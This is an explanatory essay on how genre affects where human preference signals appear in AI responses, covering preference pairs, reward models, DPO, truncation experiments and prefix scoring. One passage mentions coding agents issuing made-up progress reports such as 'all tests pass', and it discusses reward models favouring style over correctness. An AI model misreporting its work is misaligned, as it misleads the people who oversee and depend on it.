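# How kinds of writing affect where human preferences show up in AI responses

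## Preference pairs, kinds of writing and what it means for a signal to come early

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label recording which one a judge preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers of AI language models use these pairs to train models to write responses people like, and to test how well the training worked. The preference signal is whatever in the two texts makes it possible to tell which one was chosen.

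The preference signal may be spread unevenly through a response. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found that the first half of each response is nearly enough to identify the preferred one. One proposed reason is that chat responses usually put the answer first. In a proof, a program or a long report, a reader may have to read much further to tell good work from bad.

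### From prompt to label

OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early and influential use of the method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers and then compared answers that the models had written. A second model, the reward model, learned from those comparisons to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. The researchers then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same basic recipe, which starts with a model that can follow instructions, uses preference data to train a reward model, and then optimizes the first model against the reward model's scores.

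*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open collection of about 40,000 pairs from the chipmaker NVIDIA, shows how a preference pair is made. The prompts came mostly from logs of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, two different models from a pool of 17 wrote a response. Three to five people then independently compared the two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Each person justified their rating in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web to check facts but could not use AI tools.

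The researchers kept the three scores that agreed best and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two points. They then averaged the three and rounded the result to get the label. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 3 average 2.33, so the label is 2 and the second response is the chosen one. The researchers left out ties, where the average rounds to zero, when training reward models.

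The instructions to annotators also limited the kinds of writing in the collection. Annotators had to flag, rather than rate, any prompt that called for a response of more than 2,000 words. The average response was about 1,700 characters, or a few paragraphs. The collection therefore provides very little evidence of how people judge long reports.

The judge can also be another AI model. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses to each prompt and having a judge model score them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one in the pair, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The developers dropped pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that length would not be mistaken for quality.

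### From label to training

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. To learn from labels it needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in this form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

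The left side is the probability that a judge prefers the first response. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and in this formula that probability depends only on the gap between the two scores.

If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability that the judge prefers the first response is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 0.73. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same probability.

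Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable. It does this by reducing a loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. If the judge in the example chose the first response, the loss for that pair is about 0.31. If the judge chose the second, it is about 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more strongly.

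Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the usual aim of earning high reward without drifting far from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before preference training. They showed that the best solution ties the reward of a response to how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses share the prompt, so that term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss written directly in the model's own probabilities:

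$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, so $s(y)$ is how much training has raised or lowered the log-probability of a response. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method penalizes drift from the reference model. As before, training averages the loss over all pairs. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

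Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and lowered that of the rejected response by 6. The gap is $0.1 \times (4 + 6) = 1$, the same as before, so the loss is again about 0.31.

### One label for the whole response

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The rise of 4 in the example could come entirely from the first word or from small changes along the whole text, and the loss would be 0.31 in both cases.

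Reward models have the same gap. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) points out that standard training uses only the score at the final token. That score can depend on everything before it, but training does not teach the model to identify where a response became better or worse, and its outputs at earlier positions are close to noise.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how a single score can hide which parts of an answer are true. Asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes, a model incorrectly answers that it takes longer, then correctly adds in a second sentence that water boils at a lower temperature there. In this example, a conventional reward model gives the whole answer −0.35. Scoring each sentence separately for accuracy would give the first −0.5 and the second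 +0.5, so training could discourage the false claim and keep the true one.

Annotators sometimes supply more than a verdict. Those who worked for Wang and colleagues wrote short justifications, which might mention a particular line, and their guidelines included checkboxes for faults such as incorrect or missing information. But neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the DPO loss uses this information. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *S2T-RLHF* that a single score "offers no guidance" on how to divide the credit within a long response. They also warn that spreading one score over individual words can amplify noise in the labels.

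So anyone who wants to know where a preference comes from has to find out by experimenting with the texts. The result may depend a good deal on the kind of text.

### Genre and the answer-first convention

A genre is a kind of writing with shared conventions about order and form, such as a chat answer, a proof, a program or a report. Each can present the same facts in a different order, with different things left to the end.

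Answer-first is the convention of stating the answer or conclusion before the reasons and details. A reply that opens with "Yes, you can freeze it" and then explains how is answer-first, but one that works through the considerations and reaches "yes" in its last line is not, even if its sentences are just as good.

Decisive content is the part of a response that settles, for a careful and competent judge, which of two responses is better. It might be a single figure, one faulty step in an argument, or a weakness that builds up over many pages. A task is late-decided if its decisive content usually lies in the second half of the response.

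### Four meanings of "early"

"The preference signal comes early" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to show one and wrongly conclude another. An invented preference pair helps to tell them apart.

In the prompt, a user asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:10 and the journey takes 95 minutes. The chosen response is "Certainly. 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, so it arrives at 15:45." The rejected response is "Sure. 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, so it arrives at 15:35." The responses differ in their first word and in the arrival time at the end, but only the arrival time matters to someone meeting the train.

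Early evidence means that the text showing a response's quality is near its beginning. This pair does not have early evidence, but it would if both responses dropped the greeting and opened with the arrival time. Everything after the opening would then be identical, so the opening could not predict any later difference in quality. The annotator might still read both responses to the end and do the sum before choosing. If the developers kept the pair for testing, it would not change any model.

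An early forecast is possible even when the evidence comes late. With the original wording, if the better of the two models that wrote these responses usually starts with "Certainly", a program given only the first word of each response could pick the correct one most of the time, even though "Certainly" is no better an answer than "Sure". The annotator can still wait for the figure, and the pair can still go unused in training. Such habits could also exist in real collections. Wang and colleagues, for example, took the two responses in each pair from different models.

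Nikulkov makes this idea precise using prefixes, where a prefix is the part of a response from its first word up to some chosen point. On this account, a prefix's score should be the average final score of the responses that continue from it, which is "not intrinsic prefix quality". So the same prefix can deserve a different score when a different model writes the rest.

An early verdict shows only that the judge decided early. Suppose now that right and wrong answers open with "Certainly" or "Sure" at random. An annotator in a hurry likes the sound of "Certainly" and chooses that response before reaching the arrival time. The label happens to be correct, but the opening neither showed the quality of the answer nor predicted it. Again, this can happen without anyone having trained a model on the pair.

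Early change concerns the model after training. Suppose the greetings are still random, but the annotator reads both responses in full and chooses by the figure alone, and developers then train a model on this pair with DPO. The loss depends only on each response's total log-probability, so the model could reduce it largely by making "Certainly" more probable and "Sure" less probable, while its arithmetic barely changes. Over thousands of pairs with random greetings, this effect should mostly average out.

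These distinctions matter when interpreting experiments. If a program can predict labels from the openings of responses, the cause may be early evidence, an early forecast or an early verdict. Qi and colleagues define the signal as the inherent difference in quality between two responses, which is closest to early evidence. They support the claim that it comes early partly with models trained on shortened responses, and partly with the finding that a DPO-trained model departs most from its reference model in its first words. The first result fits any of those three meanings, while the second directly measures only early change.

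### The hypothesis

The hypothesis under test is that quality is visible in the opening of a chat answer, because the convention in chat is to give the answer first, but not in the opening of a proof, a piece of code or a long report.

There is some reason to take it seriously. Qi and colleagues worried that their result might be a by-product of how language models write, with each word depending on the ones before it. They repeated the work on responses and preferences from people and found much the same pattern, which they attributed to the structure of the response itself. This is evidence against the idea that machine writing alone is responsible. But the human responses came from online forums, where people also reply to questions, so the pattern could reflect either the conventions of question-answering or something common to all writing. The researchers also acknowledge that they have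 no strong theory of which parts of a response earn a preference.

If the hypothesis is right, then with careful judges the opening should account for a smaller part of the preference in proofs, code and reports than in chat answers. Rewriting chat answers so that the answer comes last should also move the evidence towards the end, even though the content stays the same. If the openings of proofs were just as informative as those of chat answers, answer-first writing would be a poor explanation. It would then be more likely that the opening helps forecast the rest of the response from the model's habits, or that judges decide hastily. The existing studies were mostly designed to answer other questions, so they test these predictions only indirectly.

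## Where chat answers, proofs, code and reports put what decides their quality

To test this hypothesis, researchers have to list the late-decided tasks before they look at the labels. Otherwise they might call a task late-decided because its openings failed to predict the preference, and the hypothesis would come out true regardless of the data. They can sort the tasks using the prompts, the conventions of each genre and a few sample responses.

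### Where answer-first writing comes from

Journalists call their version the inverted pyramid. The first sentence or two of a news story give the most important facts, such as who did what and where, and the rest follows in order of importance. Readers can stop anywhere, and an editor short of space can cut from the bottom. Some historians find that the form became standard only in the late nineteenth century. Historians dispute the popular account that it began with reporters in the American Civil War, who wanted the main news to get through before the telegraph line failed.

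The military version is "bottom line up front", or BLUF. The US Army's correspondence regulation requires writers to put the main point first. An officer with a stack of memos can then see what each sender wants and act on it without reading to the end.

Barbara Minto developed the pyramid principle at the consulting firm McKinsey and later explained it in *The Pyramid Principle*. A report that follows the principle starts with one answer, supported by a few arguments, each with its own evidence. Minto also separated thinking from presenting. A consultant usually reasons from the facts to a conclusion, then presents the conclusion first and the facts after it.

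These traditions put the answer first but use the rest of the text differently. An editor can usually cut the last five paragraphs of a news story and leave it sound, but if a consultant's report loses its evidence, the client has little reason to trust its recommendation. Qi and colleagues shortened responses much as an editor cuts from the bottom, which should do little harm to responses built like news stories and more to those built like Minto's reports.

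### What developers ask of chat models

OpenAI wants its models to answer a question directly instead of listing facts. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France. The good reply is a single sentence naming Paris, while the bad one starts with where France is and what it is known for, and names Paris in the third sentence.

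The company also ranks a good answer, with or without an explanation after it, above reasoning that ends in a good answer. It ranks both far above a poor answer, so the answer's quality matters much more than whether it comes first. The rule is only a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the document, and the context of a conversation can override it.

OpenAI applies the ranking to a question about how many piano tuners there are in Chicago. The best reply says probably about 100 and then gives the assumptions behind the estimate. A reply that explains its reasoning first and reaches 100 at the end has "minor issues". A reply that says only "about 100" breaks the rule, as does one that opens with a million and then explains.

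Even in OpenAI's own illustrations of answer-first writing, the first sentence doesn't always show which reply is better. A reader with a feel for the numbers can choose between an answer of 100 and an answer of a million after one sentence, but the best reply and the one that stops too soon have the same first sentence and differ only in what follows.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts, or standing instructions that a model receives at the start of every conversation, for its Claude chat apps. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) asks Claude to work out the most important thing to say and then say it. After using tools such as web search, Claude should finish by stating the answer in a sentence or two. The November prompt in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) asks Claude to keep caveats short and spend most of the response on the main answer. Its instructions on tone don't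 specify whether the answer or the caveats should come first.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers who build on that model, has the plainest answer-first wording. It suggests that developers add "Lead with the outcome" to their own instructions and have the model give supporting detail and reasoning afterward, because the model can otherwise survey options it won't pursue and explain causes at length. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant made the model put the most important information first "more reliably" when people ask for advice or instructions.

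Some rules put important content at the end of a response. If a user asks for a persuasive case for a political or ethical position, Anthropic wants Claude to finish with opposing perspectives or disputes about the facts. A judge has to read the last paragraph to check whether a response did this.

None of these rules sets the order of material in a proof, a program or a long report. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* has a rule that Claude should write reports in prose without bullet points, but this covers only layout.

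Written rules are also weak evidence of what models actually write. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of current behavior. Anthropic's published prompts are incomplete, as the software developer Simon Willison found by asking Claude about a feature that the published text did not mention. His *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) reports that the model also receives unpublished instructions for particular features and tools. Many preference collections also contain responses from older models. Researchers therefore need to check the responses in a given collection to know where the answers are.

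### An invented pair for each genre

In one chat, a user asks which planet in the solar system is the hottest. The chosen response is "Venus. Its thick atmosphere traps heat and keeps the surface at about 465 °C." The rejected response is "Mercury. It is the closest planet to the Sun, and its day side reaches about 430 °C."

Only the first word is wrong. A judge who knows some astronomy can choose immediately, but one who doesn't may find Mercury more plausible because it is nearest the Sun, and the confident opening doesn't correct that impression. This judge would have to look up the answer, or read both responses to the end and notice that 465 is more than 430.

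In the proof example, the task is to prove that $n^3 - n$ is a multiple of 24 whenever $n$ is odd. Both responses state the theorem and rewrite the expression as $(n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$, a product of three consecutive whole numbers.

In the chosen response, $n-1$ and $n+1$ are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and the product is a multiple of 8. One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, the product is a multiple of 24.

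The rejected response states that the product is a multiple of 2, 3 and 4, and concludes that it must be a multiple of $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. A judge who stopped reading before the conclusion would have no reason to object, because everything up to that point is true. The conclusion is also true, but it doesn't follow, since 12 is a multiple of 2, 3 and 4 but not of 24.

**A function.** The prompt asks for Python code to find the median of a list of numbers. This is the chosen response:

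```python
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

The rejected response differs only in its last line, which averages `s[m]` and `s[m + 1]`. Both functions work on lists of odd length. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, the chosen function returns 2.5 and the rejected one returns 3.5. Given two numbers, the rejected function crashes because `s[m + 1]` refers to a third element that doesn't exist.

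The bug is in the last line only because the programmer handled odd lengths first. If the two cases were swapped, the bug would come earlier and the function would behave the same. So the bug's position depends partly on how the programmer happened to order the code.

**A report.** A town asks whether to repair or replace the boiler at its swimming pool. Both responses are 12-page reports with a summary on the first page and the same table on page 9. Repair costs €20,000 now and €15,000 a year to run, while replacement costs €60,000 now and €6,000 a year. Over ten years, repair costs €170,000 and replacement costs €120,000.

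The chosen report recommends replacement and the rejected report recommends repair, in both cases because that option is supposedly cheaper over ten years. Someone who reads only the two summaries can see that they disagree but can't tell which is right. The fault in the rejected report is a mismatch between the summary on page 1 and the table on page 9, so it has no single location. A sensible convention is to go by the last piece the judge needs, here the table, and treat the task as late-decided.

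### Claim, support and the cost of checking

In all four pairs the main claim comes early. The chat answer begins with the answer, the proof with its theorem, and the report with its recommendation. In the code, the claim is the function's name, `median`, which describes what it should compute. The genres differ more in where a judge finds support for the claim and how much work it takes to check than in where the claim appears.

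| Genre | Usual place of the claim | Usual place of the support | What a judge must do to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | First sentence | Next few sentences, or outside the response | Know the fact or look it up |
| Proof | First line, often repeated from the prompt | Every step | Follow every step |
| Code | Name or description of the function | The code itself | Run good tests, or trace each case |
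| Report | Summary | Tables, sources and argument throughout | Read it all and redo some of the sums |

An early claim helps a judge choose between two responses only if they make different claims. Answers to factual questions often do. When the task is a proof, the prompt usually states the claim, so two responses can open identically and differ only in whether they prove it. The same is true of most code, because the user has specified what the function should do.

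A judge must also be able to check the claim without the rest of the text. Anyone with a search engine can check "Venus", but nobody can look up whether the boiler recommendation is right for one town's pool. A better hypothesis would therefore be that an opening contains most of the decisive content when the responses make different claims there and the judge can check those claims without reading further. Many but not all chat questions meet these conditions. So do some requests in other genres, such as a mathematics problem that asks for a number, if the response states the number first and the judge has the correct answer.

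A judge may be able to reject a proof at a false step in line 3, but has to read to the last line to accept it. The same is true of a program if the judge reads it, though a judge who runs tests doesn't have to read it in order. Whether faults in real proofs and programs tend to come late has to be measured. If they could be anywhere, it is more accurate to say that quality is decided throughout the proof or program.

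The evidence for a claim may not be in the response. A coding agent, a model that edits and runs software over many steps, might finish with "The bug is fixed and all tests pass." Annotators need the test log to tell whether this is true. Anthropic advises developers to have the model check each such statement against the results before reporting. In Anthropic's own tests, this nearly eliminated made-up progress reports.

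When checking an answer takes too much effort, people have to judge it by appearances. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed ratings 1,396 people had given to 29,347 responses from 21 models. On average, the raters put the importance of factual, informative answers at 89 out of 100. But their ratings were associated at least as strongly with features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, as with text measures meant to capture the qualities it had asked about. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were.

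This is a correlation, and counting textual features is a crude way to measure factuality. The responses were also short, with a median of 57 words, so the result is weak evidence about reports. But judges plausibly rely on formatting and an assertive tone, which they can see almost at once. If so, when a task is hard to check, they could reach a verdict early even if the decisive content comes late. A researcher who looked only at the labels might then conclude that a report's quality is visible in its opening.

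### How hidden reasoning changes the order

Minto's consultant thinks first and then writes the conclusion at the top. Early chat models could not do this, because everything they generated went into the reply. A model that opened with "about 100 piano tuners" had to produce the number before writing anything about Chicago's population or how many pianos one person can tune in a year. The number was therefore close to a guess, and the explanation after it could easily become a justification of that guess.

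For this reason the 2025 edition of the Model Spec made an exception for models that could not reason in hidden text. On hard problems, they were to put avoiding errors ahead of answering directly, and their replies might look more like "an inner monologue than a polished textbook solution". OpenAI explained in March 2026 that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, trains its current models to work before answering. In August 2026 OpenAI removed what it called outdated guidance for models from before the reasoning era, probably including this exception.

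A reasoning model works through a problem in text that the user normally doesn't see, and then writes the reply. In the piano example, it can estimate that Chicago's pianos need 50,000 tunings a year, divide by the 500 that one tuner can do, and then open the reply with the answer, 100 tuners. Anthropic keeps Claude's reasoning in separate blocks, gives developers only a summary, and warns them against telling the model to copy its reasoning into the response.

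The part of an answer that decides its quality can move from late to early when a new model answers the same question. An older model that worked through the tuner problem in its answer would put its number at the end, and a reasoning model would put it at the start. Researchers who compare an old collection of chat answers with a new one could mistake this shift for a difference between the tasks.

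The opening of a reply may also become a better guide to the rest, because a model that has finished its reasoning can write both the answer and the explanation from the same result. But the model can still reason its way to a wrong answer, such as Mercury, and state it with complete confidence. Hidden reasoning doesn't make a proof or a report quicker to check, because the reader still needs to see the support on the page.

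Reasoning models allow a partial test of the hypothesis. Researchers could give one model the same questions with hidden reasoning on and off, and check whether the preference signal moves with the answer. But hidden reasoning would probably also improve the answers, so rewriting finished answers in a different order remains the cleaner test.

### Questions for sorting a prompt

The following questions help classify a prompt before anyone compares responses to it. Whoever classifies the prompt needs two or three sample responses from the models in use, and needs to know who the judges will be and what tools they will have.

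1. **Will the two responses usually make different main claims?** If the prompt fixes the claim, as "prove that" does, skip to question 3.
2. **Can the judge tell which claim is right without the rest of the response?** If so, the prompt is decided early when responses put the answer first, and late when they put it after visible working. If not, continue.
3. **What is the last thing the judge has to read before choosing?** If it is usually in one part of the second half, such as a closing step or a table behind the recommendation, the prompt is decided late.
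4. **Could the deciding fault be anywhere, or does quality build up across the whole text?** If either is true, the prompt is decided throughout.

The planet question is decided early for judges who know the answer or can search for it, and the boiler report is decided late. In the invented pair for the divisibility proof, the error is in the last step, but another model might make a mistake in the factoring, so the prompt belongs under "throughout" unless sample responses show that errors cluster near the end. The median function also belongs under "throughout" if people will read the code. If a computer will only run tests on it, position in the text doesn't affect the verdict.

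Short chat questions can be hard to classify. Suppose someone asks whether they can drill into a kitchen wall to put up a shelf, and both responses begin by saying yes and recommending the right wall plugs. Only one warns, in its last sentence, that cables often run straight up from a socket. Since both make the same claim, a careful judge would choose based on the warning. By these questions, the prompt is therefore decided late, even though it is an everyday request and both responses begin with the answer.

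Other prompts ask for two things at once. "Fix this function and tell me what was wrong" calls for code, whose quality may depend on all of it, and an explanation, whose quality may depend on its first sentence. It is better to classify the two parts separately, and to collect separate labels for them if the budget allows. For a very short response, such as "Paris is the capital of France", it makes little sense to ask which half decides its quality.

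Researchers should separately record how much work a claim takes to check, because a claim can come early and still be hard to check. A one-line answer about tax law may take an expert an hour. Two people should also sort at least a sample of the prompts independently. Prompts they disagree on can go into a mixed group, which researchers should analyze separately.

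## How to measure how much of a preference the opening carries

The most direct measurement is to cut both responses in a pair at the same fraction of their length, say halfway, and have a model pick the preferred one from what remains. Prefix accuracy is how often the pick matches the label. Guessing gives 50%, and even whole responses rarely give 100%, so it helps to compare the two figures after subtracting chance:

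$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{prefix accuracy} - 50}{\text{whole-response accuracy} - 50}$$

A model that is right on 70% of half responses and 80% of whole ones has a recovered share of 20/30, or 0.67.

Subtracting chance also removes the effect of random labeling mistakes. If annotators mislabel a random fraction $e$ of the pairs, the numerator and denominator both shrink by a factor of $1-2e$, which cancels. Mistakes that depend on the text, such as those made by annotators who stop reading early, don't cancel.

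Researchers have looked for an early signal by training models on shortened pairs, scoring openings with a reward model or with DPO's own probabilities, or tracking how far a trained model departs from its starting model at each word. Only the two scoring methods measure prefix accuracy directly.

### Training on shortened pairs

Qi and colleagues relied mainly on the first method in work presented at a July 2025 workshop. They cut both responses in every training pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens, kept the labels, and trained a separate reward model on each version. They tested every model on whole responses. If a model trained on openings does as well as one trained on whole responses, the openings contain enough for it to learn what the judges liked.

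The reward models started from Gemma-2B-it, a small open model from Google. The training pairs came from three public collections, Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow. The test was *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a set of 2,985 pairs in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher.

The reward model trained on whole Skywork responses scored 75.85%. It scored 75.88% when trained on only the first half of each response and 76.35% when trained on the first 40%. Training on first halves raised the RLHFlow model's score from 65.96% to 72.16% and lowered the UltraFeedback model's score from 73.91% to 73.27%.

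The half-point gain on Skywork is too small to mean much on a test of this size. It also depends on how the categories are weighted. Lambert and colleagues weight the four categories equally, but the Skywork totals don't match an equally weighted average. With equal weights, the model trained on whole responses would score 75.9% and the one trained on 40% of each response would score 75.2%. It is safer to conclude that cutting more than half of each response made little difference overall.

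Accuracy fell more when the responses were cut shorter. With only the first quarter of each response, it fell by about 6 points for Skywork and 10 points for each of the other two collections. Qi and colleagues call the drop small, but accuracy for RLHFlow was then 55.62%, not far above guessing.

The researchers also trained reward models on UltraFeedback's separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average accuracy was 88% with whole responses, 88% with half, 87% with two-fifths, 80% with a fifth and 71% with a tenth. At a tenth, instruction following fell furthest, from 91% to 69%, and truthfulness fell almost as far, from 85% to 64%. At a fifth, truthfulness had lost only 4 points, less than any other rating. It is unclear whether they shortened the test responses as well as the training responses. The four ratings measure qualities of a response,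 so they can't stand in for genres.

The same method gave similar results on the Stanford Human Preferences collection, or SHP, in which people both wrote the responses and chose between them. The total was 70.1% with whole responses, 70.6% with half, 69.9% with 40% and 67.1% with a quarter. The 3-point drop from whole responses to a quarter was the smallest of any collection.

For DPO, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on Skywork pairs. They measured how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to those of a fixed baseline model, with a correction for length:

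| Training responses | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.45% |
| Whole | 24.90% |
| First 50% | 25.19% |
| First 40% | 24.85% |
| First 33% | 23.51% |
| First 25% | 21.13% |

Training on the first half of each response kept all of the improvement, while training on the first quarter kept none. But the whole improvement was only about 3.5 points, so the test could easily miss a modest loss from cutting the responses in half.

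These results are consistent with early evidence, an early forecast or an early verdict. They are also hard to use for locating a signal, because a reward model can learn a general rule from openings and apply it anywhere in a response. For example, a model that learns from opening sentences that judges dislike arithmetic mistakes may give a lower score to a test response with a mistake in its last line. Its success would show that openings are useful for training, but not where the evidence is in the test pairs.

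The researchers also removed the endings of responses but never the beginnings, so they couldn't compare the opening with other parts. If a preference depends on something present throughout a response, such as tone or formatting, the second half might carry as much of it as the first, because the signal would be repeated rather than concentrated at the start.

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether common words carry less of a preference than rarer ones by comparing the effect of deleting the common words with that of deleting the same number of words at random. With the common words deleted, the rest of each response still agreed with human labels 61.4% of the time. A study of position could use a similar control, comparing first halves with second halves and with randomly chosen sentences of the same total length.

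### What the chat and reasoning scores can show

The RewardBench categories seem to offer a test of the genre hypothesis. If preferences are decided early in chat responses and late in reasoning responses, shortening the training responses should lower a reward model's accuracy on reasoning but not on chat. The table compares reward models trained on whole responses with those trained on only the first 40% of each response.

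| Training data | Chat, whole | Chat, 40% | Reasoning, whole | Reasoning, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 80.7% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 79.5% | 80.7% | 70.6% | 66.8% |
| RLHFlow | 95.5% | 92.9% | 59.8% | 78.9% |
| SHP | 82.0% | 81.4% | 56.2% | 54.4% |

The Skywork result goes strongly against the prediction, and the RLHFlow result also goes against it. The UltraFeedback result mildly supports it, and SHP hardly changes. Someone who saw only one row could therefore draw either conclusion, depending on the row.

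Neither conclusion would be justified, because the researchers shortened only the training pairs, not the test pairs. They cut each training collection as a whole, whatever mix of chat, code and mathematics it contained. The reasoning column therefore shows how well a model trained on shortened responses of all kinds judges complete reasoning responses. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to shorten the reasoning responses in the test pairs and see how often a suitable model still picked the right one.

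Lambert and colleagues' reasoning pairs add another difficulty. For code, they paired a correct program with a buggy one for 164 problems in each of six programming languages. For mathematics, they made 447 pairs, each with a human reference answer and a wrong answer from a language model. A reward model could do well on the mathematics pairs by preferring the style of the reference answers, without checking any steps.

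Mathematics and code each count for half of the reasoning score, and Qi and colleagues don't report the two halves separately. The Skywork model's 10.6-point rise could therefore come entirely from a 21-point rise on the mathematics pairs, and some or all of that could come from a change in which styles the model scores higher.

The scores also seem to vary a good deal between training runs. As the Skywork responses get shorter, reasoning accuracy goes from 70.4% to 77.7%, 81.0%, 70.6% and then 74.5%. There is no obvious reason why training on a third of each response should give lower accuracy than training on either 40% or a quarter. Several runs at each length would show how much of the variation is luck.

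*RM-Bench* (2024), a later benchmark, has better pairs for this purpose. For each mathematics and coding prompt, GPT-4o wrote several responses, and the researchers chose one correct and one incorrect. They checked the code with unit tests and the mathematics against known answers. The correct and incorrect mathematics responses also have nearly the same average length.

When two responses are cut at the same fraction, the longer response still has the longer opening. The first 40% of a 500-word response is twice as long as the first 40% of a 250-word response. If judges tend to prefer longer responses, a model could pick the preferred response by choosing the longer opening. Researchers can check for this by also cutting both responses after the same number of words.

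### Scoring openings with a reward model

The second method uses a reward model to score the openings of the test pairs. Like training on shortened pairs, this method can't distinguish early evidence from an early forecast or verdict.

Ordinary reward models are poor at scoring openings because they learn to score only finished responses. In an example from *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a model explains how to estimate variance. A reward model's score drops by 6.13 at the sentence "To estimate the variance of a variable, you can use the following formula:" and rises by 4.12 two lines later, when the response starts to explain the symbols. When the score drops, the response is incomplete, but the sentence has nothing wrong with it.

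Two papers from 2024 seem to disagree about whether scores for partial responses are useful. Both concern best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes many responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the best. This takes a lot of compute, and a developer could save much of it by abandoning weak responses partway through, if their partial scores predict their final scores.

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, found that responses that score higher early on tend to score higher when finished. In their example, a user asks how to hack into a bank account. A partial response that began by refusing scored 2.92, and one that began to describe what hackers do scored −1.88. The finished responses scored 8.19 and −0.50, so the refusal still scored higher. For another test, they generated 1,000 responses to one prompt and compared scores after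 256 tokens with final scores. If they had known the ideal cutoff score, they could have stopped the responses below it and saved about 85% of the tokens without losing the best response. Partial and final scores were also positively correlated across a sample of 100 prompts.

Qiu and colleagues found "barely any correlation" between scores for the first third of responses of at most 192 tokens and scores for the full responses. Cutting at natural breaks in meaning, instead of at exactly a third, helped only slightly.

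These findings are compatible. A third of 192 tokens is 64, so the second team's openings were at most a quarter as long as the first team's. The two teams used different reward models, and this analysis covered responses to a single prompt. Sun and colleagues also used a model that tends to write short responses. Any response that ended before 256 tokens would have identical partial and final scores, so including such responses would raise the correlation. Jiahao Qiu and Mengdi Wang worked on both papers and later worked with Xuan Qi on the study of shortened responses.

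The two teams' disagreement is also about a slightly different question, whether a reward model's early score predicts its own later score. A reward model that gave confident openings higher scores, and whose scores never changed as the response continued, would pass that test perfectly, however often people disagreed with it. Prefix accuracy instead compares the early score with the judges' label.

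Sun and colleagues expected the correlation to vary from prompt to prompt, as the genre hypothesis would also predict. They suggested training reward models to estimate a response's final score from any point in the response.

### A reward model that can read half a response

Nikulkov did this in April 2026 with a method called Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, or TCRM. It keeps the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the final scores and adds two terms for the scores along the way. Write $r_k$ for the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ for the final score:

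$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_K]\big)^2 \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(r_{k-1} - \text{sg}[r_k]\big)^2$$

The lookahead term penalizes each early score for differing from the final one. The smoothness term penalizes jumps between neighboring scores, since most words in a response barely affect its quality. The symbol $\text{sg}$, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the later score as fixed. Training then moves early scores toward later ones, and doesn't make the final score worse just so that it is easier to predict.

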